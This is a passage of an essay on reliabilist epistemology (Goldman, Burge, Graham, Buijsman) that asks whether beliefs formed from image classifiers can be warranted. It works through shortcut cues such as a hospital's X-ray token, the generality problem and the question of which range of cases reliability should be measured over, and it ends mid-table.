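In his 1979 paper *What Is Justified Belief?*, Alvin Goldman proposed the simplest standard, process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if the kind of process that formed it yields mostly true beliefs. Goldman observed that perception, memory and good reasoning usually give people justified beliefs and usually lead to the truth, while wishful thinking and hasty generalisation do neither. He concluded that reliability accounts for the difference in justification.

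In symbols, the reliability of a process in an environment *E* is

*R*(*E*) = P(belief is true | the process formed it in *E*).

*Why Should Warrant Persist in Demon Worlds?* (Graham, 2019) describes a simple version of the view, in which only the believer's actual surroundings matter. A process then warrants a belief formed in *E* if and only if *R*(*E*) is high. "Warrant" is roughly what Goldman calls justification. A warranted belief can be false, but knowledge requires both warrant and truth. The definition leaves open how broadly to describe the process, a difficulty known as the generality problem.

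Accuracy on a held-out test is an estimate of *R*(*E*) for one particular *E*, the source of the training images.

### The clairvoyant and the brain in a vat

In Laurence BonJour's 1980 thought experiment, a man has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. True beliefs about distant events come to him. Many readers feel that these beliefs are not justified, because from the man's own point of view it is an accident that they are true. If those readers are right, reliability is not enough for justification.

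A few years later, Stewart Cohen, Keith Lehrer and John Pollock challenged the claim that justification requires reliability. A brain in a vat of nutrients could be connected to a computer that gives it exactly the experiences of an ordinary person. The brain believes falsely that there is a red ball on a table, and nearly all its other perceptual beliefs are also false, so *R*(*E*) is close to zero. Yet it responds to its experiences just as the ordinary person does, and many people find it hard to deny that its beliefs are equally justified. If they are, justification does not require reliability, at least not where the believer is.

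### Burge's entitlement

In *Entitlement* (2020), Tyler Burge keeps reliability as a requirement and adds others. He divides warrant into justification, which depends on reasons, and entitlement, which does not. A small child who sees a red ball can know that it is red without an argument for it. She may be unable to think about her own perceptions, and so unable to reason from "I see it as red" to "it is red". Her warrant is an entitlement, and Burge thinks most perceptual beliefs in adults are warranted in the same way.

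Graham and Pedersen (2020), in *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement*, note that many readers have focused on this argument about children and ignored another. A reason, in Burge's sense, explains why something is worth believing, and only a proposition can do that. A perception is accurate or inaccurate, but it is not a proposition, so it cannot serve as a premise. A belief that comes directly from perception therefore cannot get its warrant from reasons.

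An entitlement belongs to a whole sequence of events. Light affects the eye, which is sensory registration. The visual system then forms a perceptual state, for instance one that represents a red, round body, and the perceiver forms a belief that matches it. The sequence has to meet three requirements:

- The reliability requirement is that it reliably yields accurate perceptual states, and true beliefs from those states.
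- The explanation requirement is that its reliability rests on relations to the environment that help explain why such beliefs tend to be true.
- The functioning requirement is that it works well in the particular instance.

The explanation requirement rules out beliefs that are reliable only by luck. If lightning rewired someone's brain so that they kept having true beliefs about distant events, those beliefs would be reliable but not warranted. Burge therefore agrees with BonJour that reliability is not enough. But he thinks the clairvoyant is a misleading example, because hardly anyone believes clairvoyance is possible, and this affects our reaction. If clairvoyance were a natural ability with a causal mechanism that science could explain, and the clairvoyant had no reason to doubt it, he would be in the same position as the child with the ball, who doesn't know why her eyes can be trusted.

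Burge has changed his mind about the functioning requirement. In a 2003 paper, he imagined a ray of sunlight that briefly disrupts the nerves behind the eye and produces a perceptual state that does not fit the scene. He suggested that the perceiver might keep her entitlement because the system as a whole is still reliable. He now considers that a mistake and holds that a belief resulting from a malfunction lacks warrant even if the malfunction happens to produce true beliefs reliably.

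### Normal conditions

Burge deals with the brain in a vat by measuring reliability in a normal environment. The normal conditions for a perceptual belief are those in which the perceptual state, the process and the belief got their contents. For example, they came to be about roundness or redness through a long history of causal contact with round or red things. Normal conditions need not be common, or typical of where the perceiver now lives. Conditions that have since sustained those contents also count, because a perceptual system that spent long enough in new surroundings could acquire new contents.

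His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Warrant has to be conducive to knowledge, so an entitlement requires reliability of some kind.
2. A perceptual belief gets its entitlement from being the type of belief it is, formed in the way it is, and not from the support of other beliefs.
3. No type of perceptual belief is reliable everywhere, because any perceiver could be in surroundings that look normal and are not.
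4. The reliability that matters must therefore have some non-accidental connection with the type of belief.
5. Only the conditions that gave the belief its content have that connection, because they made it the type of belief it is.

Burge requires *R*(*N*), reliability in the normal environment, to be high, whatever *R*(*E*) is in the perceiver's current environment. Suppose a woman's visual beliefs are right 95% of the time in normal conditions, and someone moves her brain to a vat in her sleep. On simple reliabilism, her beliefs lack warrant because her reliability in the vat is about zero. On Burge's view, she remains entitled to them because of her 95% reliability in normal conditions, although she no longer knows much about her surroundings. The same holds for a brain that has always been in a vat, provided that its visual system evolved in an ordinary environment or that the scientists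 stimulating it copied their stimuli from one. A brain with no such link to ordinary objects could not have perceptions of red balls.

A perceptual system may be unreliable even in normal conditions. Evolution favours survival, and a fast response that is often wrong can aid survival more than a slow one that is usually right. Graham mentions Burge's example of a rabbit whose visual system represents danger. If most of these representations are false, they may still help the rabbit survive, but they do not meet the reliability requirement.

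### Graham's functional account

Graham agrees that the brain in a vat has warranted beliefs but finds Burge's explanation incomplete. On Graham's reconstruction, Burge argues that since warrant is compatible with occasional error caused by abnormal conditions, it must also be compatible with constant error caused by them. A critic can accept the premise and still ask why a perceiver who is almost always wrong has anything of value. The critic can also reject the premise and say that warrant tolerates only errors that occur in normal conditions, such as the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. On this stricter view, warrant requires both that *R*(*N*) is high and that the perceiver is in *N*.

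Graham answers with the example of a car on a mechanic's lift. The car is going nowhere, but the mechanic can see that the engine and wheels work as they should. The visual system of a brain in a vat can likewise work as it should while all its results are false. Graham suggests two grades of warrant. A belief has the lower grade if the process that formed it functions normally and would be reliable in normal conditions. It has the higher grade if the perceiver is also in normal conditions, so that the process actually leads to the truth. The beliefs of the brain in the vat have only the lower grade.

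In his own account, which *Perceptual Entitlement and Natural Norms* summarises, warrant consists in the normal functioning of a process whose function is to produce true beliefs reliably. A process gets its function from its history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helps explain why hearts exist today. Likewise, if we have our visual systems partly because forming true beliefs helped our ancestors survive, then forming true beliefs is one of those systems' functions. Clairvoyance caused by a lightning bolt has no such history, so it has no function and gives no warrant.

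Burge relies less on this kind of history. He regards biological functions as practical, because they concern survival and reproduction. In his view, beliefs have a different function, which is to be true, and they have it simply because they are beliefs. Anyone applying these accounts to a machine has to choose between them, because a trained network has some kind of selection history, but it is doubtful that it has beliefs.

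### The internalist reply

Internalists hold that warrant depends only on what is in the believer's own mind. This explains why the brain in the vat has the same warrant as an ordinary person, since they have the same experiences and beliefs. It can also explain why the clairvoyant lacks warrant, since he has neither a reason for his beliefs nor an experience that supports them. James Pryor, for example, holds that if something perceptually seems to be so, that alone gives a person some justification for believing it.

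Part of the motivation comes from an old sceptical argument set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception*. Appearances can mislead, so we need a good reason to trust them. But every reason we could give, such as that scientists cannot yet stimulate brains precisely enough to produce false experiences, itself depends on perception. Externalists such as Burge reply that perceivers do not need such a reason if their perception is in fact reliable. To internalists, this looks like changing the subject, because people who wonder whether to trust their eyes learn nothing from being told that they may if their eyes are trustworthy.

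Graham and Pedersen report a more moderate objection from John McDowell. He grants that children and animals have a kind of perceptual knowledge without reasons, but thinks adult knowledge is different. An adult can easily think "I see that the ball is red" and offer this as a reason. Burge replies that using such a thought as a reason takes more skill than it seems, including the ability to withdraw it in response to objections, and he doubts that every adult who knows things by sight has this skill.

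Burge's main argument against internalism is that warrant can never prevent knowledge. If a creature's colour vision is usually wrong in its natural surroundings, its correct colour beliefs are true by luck, and they are not knowledge because they come from that visual system. Yet they would be warranted if experience alone gave warrant. The argument is strong if warrant is by definition something that leads towards knowledge, but it has less force against an internalist who wants to know whether someone believes sensibly, given what she has to go on. Burge accepts that this question is coherent and useful for some purposes, so part of the dispute is about which of two good qualities should be called warrant.

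The table compares the accounts, leaving aside reasons the believer may have to doubt the belief.

| Case | Simple reliabilism | Burge's entitlement | Graham's two grades | Internalism based on experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sight | Warranted | Warranted | Both grades | Warranted |
| Clairvoyance from a lightning bolt | Warranted | Not warranted | Neither grade | Not warranted without a fitting experience |
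| Clairvoyance that evolved as a reliable sense | Warranted | Warranted | Both grades | Depends on whether an experience comes with it |
| An ordinary perceiver moved to a vat | Not warranted | Warranted | Lower grade only | Warranted |

Crispin Wright uses "entitlement" in another sense, to mean the right to assume, without evidence, that a method is working in suitable conditions. Graham and Pedersen discuss an example in which visitors to a zoo see striped animals and conclude that they are zebras. The animals' appearance is no evidence that they aren't mules painted with stripes, since painted mules would look the same. Wright accepts that a reliable process can give knowledge, but he thinks reliabilism does not explain what gives people the right to claim that conditions are suitable.

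A hospital that buys a diagnostic network has a similar problem. The network's answers are no evidence that the network can classify the hospital's kind of scans. But the hospital doesn't have to take this for granted, because it can compare the answers with what doctors later learn about the patients.

### A hospital's mark

The chapters by Burge and Graham are about people and other animals, not image classifiers. Either philosopher might reject extending these requirements to classifiers, starting with the assumption that a classifier's output can stand in for a belief.

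The pneumonia network identified hospitals from a metal token in the X-ray. Suppose a chest hospital and a general hospital each X-ray 100 people, and 90 of those at the chest hospital have pneumonia but only 10 at the general hospital do. A rule that classifies an X-ray as pneumonia whenever the chest hospital's token appears is right about 90 people at each hospital, or 90% overall. If the chest hospital then starts to X-ray everyone it admits, and only 10 of the next 100 people have pneumonia, the rule is right about 10 people there and still 90 at the general hospital. Its accuracy falls to 50%, as the grass rule's did in the second region.

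According to simple reliabilism, the rule's answers were warranted only before the change. The explanation requirement is harder to apply because it depends on why the token was correlated with the disease.

In the early COVID-19 datasets that DeGrave and colleagues criticised, a mark that shows where an X-ray came from indicates the disease only because of how the datasets were assembled. Nothing about patients or hospitals would lead us to expect the same link elsewhere. This case corresponds to the lightning bolt, and the mark fails the explanation requirement.

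The chest hospital's token is less clear-cut. Doctors may send their sickest patients there for decades. The environment would then explain the link between the token and disease, and the link would appear in any fair sample of X-rays from the two hospitals. But Burge also asks for a systematic connection with the subject matter that makes the belief true, which here is the state of one patient's lungs. The infection causes the cloudy patch on the scan, whereas the token would be there even if the lungs were clear.

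Burge's remarks on statistical evidence apply here. Someone who knows that nine tenths of the balls in a bowl are red has a warranted belief that the first ball out will be red, but she doesn't know that it will be, even if it is. Similarly, a doctor who knew that 90% of the chest hospital's X-rays show pneumonia could treat the token as a reason to expect the disease before looking at the lungs. The network has no knowledge of this proportion to reason from. So the token probably fails the explanation requirement even when the link is real, because it provides no connection with the individual patient. This fault is narrower than being a product of how people collected the images.

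Grass is a harder case than the token, because the background does depend on the individual animal, if only through the farmer's decision.

The functioning requirement does little to exclude shortcuts. When a network labels a cow on a beach "camel", it runs the same calculations that gave the right answers on pasture. An adversarial perturbation does not disrupt the calculations either, since it changes only the input pixels. Both errors resemble what Burge calls brute error, in which a system works well but errs because of its situation. The clearest counterpart of the ray of sunlight would be a hardware fault that alters a stored weight, or software that swaps the red and blue grids before the network receives them.

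### Can training confer a function?

Graham's account may suit machines better, because historical functions need not come from evolution. On the theory he uses, anything that exists because of its predecessors' effects can have a function, including a tool, a word or a habit. Learning can count as selection too. Gradient descent gives a network its weights because of their effect on its answers. If this counts as selection, giving the right label is a good candidate for the network's function.

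The comparison between training and natural selection is open to doubt. Hearts spread through a population because animals with better hearts left more offspring, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights and makes no copies. The process is closer to natural selection when developers train fifty networks, keep the most accurate one and install it in a thousand clinics.

If training does confer a function, even answers based on shortcuts could have some warrant. Graham reads Burge as saying that a system functions normally when it works as it did when its states acquired their contents. Graham's own account similarly ties normal functioning to selection. Training kept the pneumonia network's response to the token because it helped the network give the right labels, so answering by the token would be its normal way of functioning. If the training conditions also count as its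 normal conditions, though this is open to dispute, the rule was reliable in normal conditions. The network's answers would then have the lower grade of warrant even at a hospital where the token does not help predict pneumonia, just as the brain in the vat's beliefs do.

One way to avoid this is to define the network's function by what its designers wanted, which was to detect pneumonia, not to recognise hospitals. The network would then be a badly designed tool that works exactly as built. But this changes the account, because the standard now comes from what people intended rather than from the past performance that led to the system's being selected. It also brings back the difficulty that designers often cannot write down the rule they want.

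Historical accounts have another odd consequence for networks. Suppose someone sets a network's weights at random and happens to get the same numbers as a trained one. The two networks give identical answers to every image, so a hospital would have no reason to prefer either. Yet on these accounts the trained network may have a function, while the random one, like the clairvoyant after the lightning bolt, has none.

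### Constancy and unchanged answers

Burge starts with perception, and he holds that a system perceives if and only if it has perceptual constancies. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, explain these with a square table. As you walk around it, its image on your retina changes, but you still see one square table. Each image could also have come from a table of another shape. The visual system settles on one possible cause, without any reasoning by the perceiver, through what Burge calls formation principles. These are automatic, law-like transformations that favour causes common in our surroundings over unlikely ones, such as a table that keeps changing shape.

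Frogs have a constancy for size. Researchers once thought that certain cells in a frog's eye made it snap at any small, dark spot moving on its retina. Later work showed that frogs respond to the real size of things. The size of an image, measured as an angle *θ*, depends on the object's size *S* and its distance *D*:

*θ* ≈ *S*/*D*.

An insect 1 centimetre across at a distance of 10 centimetres spans the same visual angle as a 10-centimetre object at 1 metre, about 0.1 radians. To snap at the insect and ignore the larger object, the frog's visual system has to combine the angle *θ* with information about the distance *D*, in effect estimating size as *S* ≈ *θD*.

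Many tests of image classifiers also check whether the output stays the same when the input changes. A good classifier should give the same answer when the bird moves from water to land, when the object moves to a corner, or when another camera takes the picture. This stability resembles constancy, but constancy, like the counterfactual tests, also requires the response to change when the thing itself changes.

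A classifier that passes both kinds of test may still lack a constancy in Burge's sense. It could recognise cows at any distance by ignoring how large they appear, without estimating their real size. The frog's visual system, by contrast, uses the variation in its input to recover a property of the object. A network would provide better evidence of constancy if its estimates of an object's real size, shape or colour stayed correct as distance, angle and lighting varied, and changed when the object itself changed.

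Even then, the constancy might apply to the wrong object. A network could recognise the hospital's token under any exposure and at any angle. It would then perceive at most the token, and the inference from the token to "pneumonia" would still need separate warrant.

### Does a classifier perceive or believe anything?

Philosophers disagree about whether constancy is enough for perception. Adams and Maher compare it with shivering, whose function is to indicate that the body is too cold. Shivering can also go wrong, since it can occur when the body is warm, but nobody would say that it represents anything. According to Burge, the difference is that a constancy responds to distant objects and not to the body's own state. Adams and Maher see no reason why distance should matter. They also don't think that a changing image on the retina is essential, since a sphere has the same outline from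 every side and we still perceive it as a sphere.

Adams and Maher argue for a stricter condition, that a system represents things in its own right only if it can change its behaviour when it is inaccurate. A person who thinks "I should shut my mouth" can respond to her own failure, whereas a window that should be shut depends on somebody else to uphold the standard. A classifier in use is like the window, because it normally has fixed weights and gets no feedback on whether it was right. During training its weights do change in response to errors, but people supply the labels that identify those errors. We might count the training program as part of the system, though hardly the people who wrote the labels.

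A further obstacle is that vision models may not have beliefs. In Burge's account, beliefs are propositional and can serve as premises in reasoning, and a believer has to take account of evidence against them. An image classifier that turns pixels into a thousand scores has no such beliefs. A vision-language model is a better candidate because it produces sentences and can revise them during a conversation, but producing a sentence is not obviously the same as believing it.

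For Burge, a classifier's lack of consciousness would not settle whether it could have warrant. People with blindsight, who have damage to the visual part of the brain, report no awareness of objects in part of their visual field. Some can still reach for an object there with their hand opened to the right width. Burge regards this as unconscious perception and thinks a more reliable and confident version could give knowledge. An internalist who bases warrant on conscious experience would have to rule out an unconscious classifier from the start.

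Anyone who finds these obstacles decisive can instead apply the requirements to the doctor who uses the network. Burge counts seeing through glasses as part of a person's own competence. He does not count finding the truth through a machine to which a benevolent scientist has secretly connected someone, and he leaves the harder cases open. A diagnostic network that a doctor has knowingly used for years falls between the glasses and the secret machine. If the doctor also has reasons to trust the network, such as its record with her own patients, her warrant is a justification and not an entitlement.

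### Diagnoses and X-ray machines

Burge reserves the term "perceptual belief" for beliefs that add nothing to what the visual system represents, such as colour, shape, motion and the presence of a body. By this definition, a diagnosis would not count even if a human expert formed it at a glance. Burge thinks it unlikely that the visual system has a category for mules, playing cards or X-ray machines. When people instantly recognise an X-ray machine, they see a body of a certain shape and size, and their memory links that shape with the concept of an X-ray machine. Most ImageNet classes are like these categories, and "pneumonia" is even further from shape and colour.

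Such beliefs can still be warranted without reasons. Burge allows an entitlement to the belief that something is an X-ray machine if the belief comes from a reliable, well-functioning and "appropriately grounded" ability to associate. This is the most promising standard for a trained classifier, because training produces something close to learned association. But Burge does not develop it, and the main difficulty is saying what counts as appropriate grounding. The history that gave perceptual states their content also determines which conditions are normal for them. An association between a shadow on a scan and a disease could be grounded in the way the disease affects the lungs, in years of corrected practice, or only in a set of labelled files.

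In *Against the Very Idea of a Perceptual Belief*, Helton and Nanay (2023) doubt that a clear line separates perceptual beliefs from others. When we see a cat behind a picket fence, our visual system fills in the hidden parts, and how it does so often depends on what we know about cats. In those cases, a belief based on what we see owes some of its warrant to other beliefs. They suggest that beliefs can be more or less perceptual. If they are right, a diagnosis differs from "that is round" only in degree, and there is less need for a separate standard. Some of their other objections have less force against Burge. For example, they criticise the idea that a perception and a belief can have the same propositional content, but Burge already denies that perceptions are propositional.

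### Chick sexing

Chick sexers sort newly hatched chicks into males and females, which look almost alike. Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar studied the skill in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987). Experts sorted 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy, looking at each for less than half a second. They had learned mainly through long practice, and philosophers often cite them as people who know something without being able to say how they know it.

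The cue used to sex chicks is easier to explain than its reputation suggests. Biederman and Shiffrar showed 18 photographs to people with no experience of the task, who did slightly better than chance. They then taught these beginners where to find a small structure that bulges in males and is flat or hollow in females. After that instruction, the beginners did about as well as a group of experts on the same photographs, and the picture-by-picture correlation between the two groups' answers rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

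Chick sexing seems to meet all three of Burge's requirements, if we extend them to learned associations. Sexers are reliable because of the chick itself, whose sex determines the shape they recognize. A sexer who cannot describe this shape has no reason she could state, but entitlement does not require one. By the same argument, a diagnostic network is not defective just because nobody can describe its cue, provided that the cue depends on the disease.

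A trainee at a hatchery that delivers most of its males in blue crates might unknowingly learn to go by the crates. She would be right 98% of the time, feel as confident as an expert, and be no better able to explain how she does it. Her accuracy would depend on how the hatchery packs its chicks, just as the network's depended on which patients went to which hospital. The difference between her and an expert would show up with a delivery in plain crates, but not in her record at that hatchery or her own account of her skill.

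## Which cases should count when reliability is measured

Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into waterbirds and landbirds. It is right whenever the background matches the bird, and right about 20% of the other pictures. If *a* is the share of pictures in which bird and background match, its accuracy is

*R* = *a* + 0.2 × (1 − *a*).

| Pictures counted | Share that match | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
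| A collection with the proportions of the Waterbirds training set | 95% | 96% |
| A balanced collection | 50% | 60% |
| Only the pictures that don't match | 0% | 20% |

The classifier gives the same answer to a given picture in all three rows. Under process reliabilism, we therefore can't judge whether someone who believes the classifier's answers is justified until we decide which pictures count. The pictures that count make up the range of evaluation.

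Naming a set of pictures is not quite enough, because the first two rows contain the same kinds of picture in different proportions. A complete measure also has to give each case *x* a weight *P*(*x*), with the weights adding up to 1:

*R* = Σ<sub>x</sub> *P*(*x*) · *c*(*x*),

where *c*(*x*) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

### The generality problem

A reliabilist also has to say which process is being assessed. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and forms the belief that there is a maple tree near the house. The events in Smith's eyes and brain happen only once, so only a type of process can have a success rate, and the process behind her belief belongs to many types. One is forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. Another is recognising a maple by the look of its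 leaves, which is more reliable. A third is identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually unreliable, although here the obstruction is a pane of glass. The generality problem is to say which of these types has to be reliable for her belief to be justified.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general rule, since anyone can get the right verdicts by picking a convenient type for each case. The rule must give defensible verdicts, and it must not covertly bring in another theory of justification, for example by making "belief based on adequate evidence" one of the types.

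Burge thinks the generality problem is a pseudo-problem that arises because philosophers pay too little attention to the kinds of psychological process that explain people's beliefs. But Conee and Feldman had already argued that psychology offers too many such kinds. A pot of water boiling at sea level is an instance of boiling water at sea level, of boiling water and of boiling a liquid, and all three are physically real. Similarly, Smith's belief is an instance of her disposition to respond to one particular leaf shape, of a broader one to recognise maples and of a still broader one to sort trees by shape.

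Choosing the narrowest type does not help. Conee and Feldman imagine Jones, who believes that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. If only elms have leaves with exactly that look, the process that leads from this look to this belief is always right, so Jones's belief counts as justified even though he reached it by numerology.

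Burge's remark is more helpful for a network, because researchers can test which cue it uses. If the network's answer changes when they change the background but not when they change the bird, "labelling birds by their background" explains its answers better than "labelling birds" does. This narrows down the types but does not settle which range of cases should count. A rule that used only the background would correctly label 95% of the birds in the first collection and 50% of those in the second.

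Conee and Feldman treat the choice of situations as a separate task. For their purposes, they adopt William Alston's suggestion that a type of process is reliable if most of the beliefs it would produce in many different everyday situations would be true. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) lists two other options: situations close to the believer's own and situations that are normal for the process.

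### Buijsman's argument for a smaller range

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman uses image classifiers to argue that reliabilists have measured reliability too broadly. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, imagines a person at a computer who cannot see a picture but reads the system's answer, "this image contains a dog", and believes it. His argument has six steps:

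1. A belief is justified only if the process that formed it is reliable.
2. The process here is believing whatever the system answers, and it is the same process for every picture.
3. Nearly every vision model is unreliable over all the inputs it could receive.
4. People can nevertheless gain justified beliefs from such models.
5. So the reliability that matters must be reliability over a smaller range of inputs.
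6. Believing a machine is not fundamentally different from other ways of forming beliefs, so the same holds for all of them.

The third premise is easy to accept if "all" means every possible grid of pixel values. A 224 by 224 grid of random pixel values looks like television static. Almost every possible image looks like this, so photographs have practically no effect on the total if all images count equally. Most classifiers have no "none of these" output, and even those that have one may not produce it for static. Salvatore and colleagues found in 2026 that networks still confidently assign noise-like images to ordinary classes.

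In support of the fourth premise, Buijsman points out that vision models do rather well in self-driving cars on highways. He also mentions a simple program that predicts house prices better than people do for the types of house in its training data, and worse for other types. These examples show that a system can be accurate over a limited range, but they don't settle whether its users' beliefs are justified. Most users have heard that the system did well in tests, which gives them a reason to believe it. In Buijsman's simplest case, the user lacks that reason and so resembles the clairvoyant who has no idea why his beliefs come true. People who think the clairvoyant lacks justification may say the same of the user.

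The argument also does less damage to Alston's definition than to one that counts all possible inputs, because static is not a typical input. Buijsman's example of gender classification applies to both definitions. One system was right about 99% of the time for white men but only 65.3% of the time for the group where it did worst. If half the people it classified came from each group, its accuracy over typical inputs would be about 82%. That is too low for the first group and too high for the second, so a belief about one person should not depend on it.

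### Unusual poses and natural hard images

Buijsman argues that vision models would fail even if we counted only realistic pictures. His main evidence is a 2019 study by Alcorn and colleagues, who tested a network on vehicles seen from many angles. The network recognised a school bus and a motor scooter with full confidence when they were in their usual positions, but it labelled a scooter doing a wheelie a "parachute" and an overturned bus a "snowplow". It misclassified 97% of the possible poses.

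The 97% figure gives every pose the same weight, although buses are rarely upside down. If 999 of every 1,000 buses that a camera photographs are in a position the network recognises, the network identifies at least 99.9% of them correctly. The figure shows that the network had not learned to recognise a bus from every side, but it does not predict how often the network would fail on a road.

Later models improved unevenly. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) report in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* that EfficientNet, the most robust of 37 networks in an earlier comparison, failed on 14.5% of random poses. Their own test used 3D models of 51 objects, upright and rotated, with no background. Each person or model chose between two names for the object, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

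| | Accuracy on rotated objects |
|---|---|
| People with unlimited time | 98.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7% |
| Best network without language (SWAG) | 70.1% |

The networks had almost no trouble with upright objects. The tested versions of GPT-4 and Claude did significantly worse on rotated objects than on upright ones, so training with language was not enough to solve the problem. People also needed time to recognize rotated objects. When they saw a picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy on these objects fell towards that of the networks.

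The test was harder for networks because nearly half of the rotated pictures were chosen from those EfficientNet had misclassified. Even on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had recognised, SWAG scored 82%, well below people. Choosing between two names is also much easier than choosing among a thousand.

*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) warned that more varied training data would be hard to get, since it would require an enormous number of photographs of objects in odd positions, or a large library of good 3D models that did not yet exist. Gemini's score shows that at least one model had largely overcome the problem with unusual poses by 2024, and newer models may do better still. Unusual poses are therefore no longer good evidence that vision models in general fail on realistic pictures. Models still make mistakes on other kinds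 of unusual pictures, such as the altered ones in CounterCount (2026), though some of those show things that never occur.

Buijsman also cites unaltered photographs that mislead classifiers. Classifiers labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana" and a mushroom on some wood "nail". Researchers collected these photographs because networks got them wrong, so the error rate on the collection is a poor guide to how common such errors are elsewhere.

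The range of cases also needs limits in time. Programs that predicted demand for products were accurate until the COVID-19 pandemic, when people suddenly bought far more hand gel and face masks. Fraud detectors had treated sudden purchases of garden equipment as suspicious, but during the pandemic such purchases stopped being a good sign of fraud. If we average a program's accuracy over its whole history, the program may still look reliable long after its answers have become useless.

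### Would a narrower process type do the same job?

A reliabilist could describe the process more narrowly instead of restricting the range. "Believing the bird classifier" produces a true belief 60% of the time on the balanced collection, but "believing the bird classifier about a picture in which bird and background match" always does. Buijsman accepts that this is possible in theory but objects that the main answers to the generality problem do not support such narrow process types.

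Juan Comesaña classifies belief-forming processes by the evidence for the belief. The user's evidence is always that the system gave a certain answer, whatever was in the picture. Erik Olsson and Martin Jönsson go by how people ordinarily describe the way someone formed a belief, and people would probably say that the user believes the answer "because the AI says so". Jack Lyons goes by the steps of the mental process and the factors that systematically alter those steps. An unusual picture makes the answer less reliable, but it doesn't change how a user who never sees the picture thinks about the answer. All three accounts therefore put good and bad answers under one broad type.

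James Beebe's account gives narrow types by dividing a process by every factor that affects its chance of producing a true belief, until no such factor remains. Buijsman repeats an objection from Julien Dutant and Olsson that this divides processes too finely. Suppose someone multiplies positive whole numbers by adding them. This works only for 2 × 2, so that one problem becomes a perfectly reliable type. With the bird classifier, we would first separate the matching pictures from the others, then look for whatever distinguishes the 20% of the others that the classifier gets right. We would end up with one type containing only true beliefs and another containing only false ones, so every true belief would be justified simply because it was true.

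The objection works against Beebe's rule, but a smaller range could fail in the same way. Measuring a process over certain cases gives the same percentage as defining the process to include only those cases and measuring it over all of them. Conee and Feldman's demand for a general rule therefore applies to ranges too. Buijsman recognises the danger and requires us to choose the range without first checking where the process succeeds. He also wants the range to be reasonably large, so that it contains more than just 2 × 2.

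Baker-Hytch, in *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, doubts that any way of choosing the cases will work. He argues that no type of process gives the intuitively correct verdict when someone reaches a belief by a complex inference to the best explanation.

### Fake barns

Philosophers discussed which cases should count long before image classifiers. Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, describes Henry, who is driving through the countryside and points out a barn to his son. The barn is real and Henry sees it clearly, but the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road, and he would have mistaken any of them for a barn. Goldman expects most readers to say that Henry does not know he has seen a barn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemology*, Goldman credits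 the example to Carl Ginet.

Goldman argues that knowing something requires telling it apart from the relevant alternatives, and that the facades make one alternative relevant. He then asks whether it would matter if the only facades were in Sweden, or if Sweden had once had a single facade that was now gone. He leaves open whether such questions have a correct answer. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Anti-Individualism* notes that some philosophers reject the usual verdict on Henry, and adds that his belief does come, in a lawlike way, from the presence of a real barn.

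Henry's evidence is the same with or without the facades, so Goldman's case concerns knowledge more than justification. *Transglobal Reliabilism* (Henderson and Horgan, 2006) uses two variants to test what justification requires. In both, every yellow building in the district is a real barn, and the facades are other colours. Athena has long experience of barns and recognises them by their general look. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday, a yellow one, and now believes that every yellow building is a barn.

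Suppose the district has 10 yellow barns and 90 facades. Athena takes all 100 for barns and is right 10% of the time. Fortuna picks out only the 10 yellow barns and is right every time. She has learned a shortcut that happens to work in the district. Outside it, she takes yellow houses for barns and misses red barns, while Athena is nearly always right.

Henderson and Horgan think that Athena is justified and Fortuna is not, because they hold that justification requires reliability across a wide range of possible environments, which they call transglobal reliability. Buijsman sides with Graham, who considers this too demanding. Some birds recognise mates by beak colour, which works in their habitat but would fail in many others. Graham thinks that Fortuna's mistake is to depend on luck, and that a process only needs to be reliable in normal conditions, as long as this reliability is not accidental.

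### What is normal for a classifier?

Graham measures reliability in the conditions in which a process acquired its function. For a classifier, these might be the conditions in its training images. Buijsman objects that training images often leave out normal cases. For example, a few pieces of black and white tape on a stop sign made one network read it as a speed limit sign. Stop signs with something stuck to them are common enough, so Buijsman thinks the fault lies with the data, not with the decision to use the network on real roads. Similarly, other faces are still normal cases when a dataset consists mainly of white men's faces.

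Buijsman next considers using the designers' intentions to decide which cases count. The altered stop sign would then be a normal case, because the designers of a self-driving car want it to read such signs. But if designers are too ambitious, their system would count as unreliable even in the places where it works. Designers can also be too modest. The developers of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, probably set out to build a larger version of its predecessor and were surprised by how many tasks it could do. Buijsman thinks people should still be able to gain justified beliefs from uses the developers didn't foresee.

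A third possibility is to define normal conditions as those in which a process can fulfil its function, a view that Beddor attributes in different forms to Burge, Graham and others. This could make the standard too easy to meet. If the bird classifier's function is to give the right label, someone could argue that its normal conditions are those in which the background matches the bird, where it is always right. We therefore need a way to identify normal conditions that does not depend on the classifier's success. For animals we can use their history, but for classifiers that means going back to the training images.

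### Similar contents and similar inputs

To judge a particular belief, Buijsman himself would take the cases with similar contents, then keep only those with similar inputs. The process must be reliable over these cases, and its reliability must not be an accident. His proposal does not use the idea of normal conditions.

Contents are restricted because a classifier can be good at one label and bad at another. Buijsman cites a 2021 study by Wong and colleagues in which vision models recognised teapots, cats and hammers well but screens and printers badly. For the belief "this is a hammer", he counts both the pictures that the system labels "hammer" and the pictures of hammers that it misses.

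Here is how this works for 1,000 pictures from the invented bird classifier, half of them waterbirds, with 95% of the backgrounds matching:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
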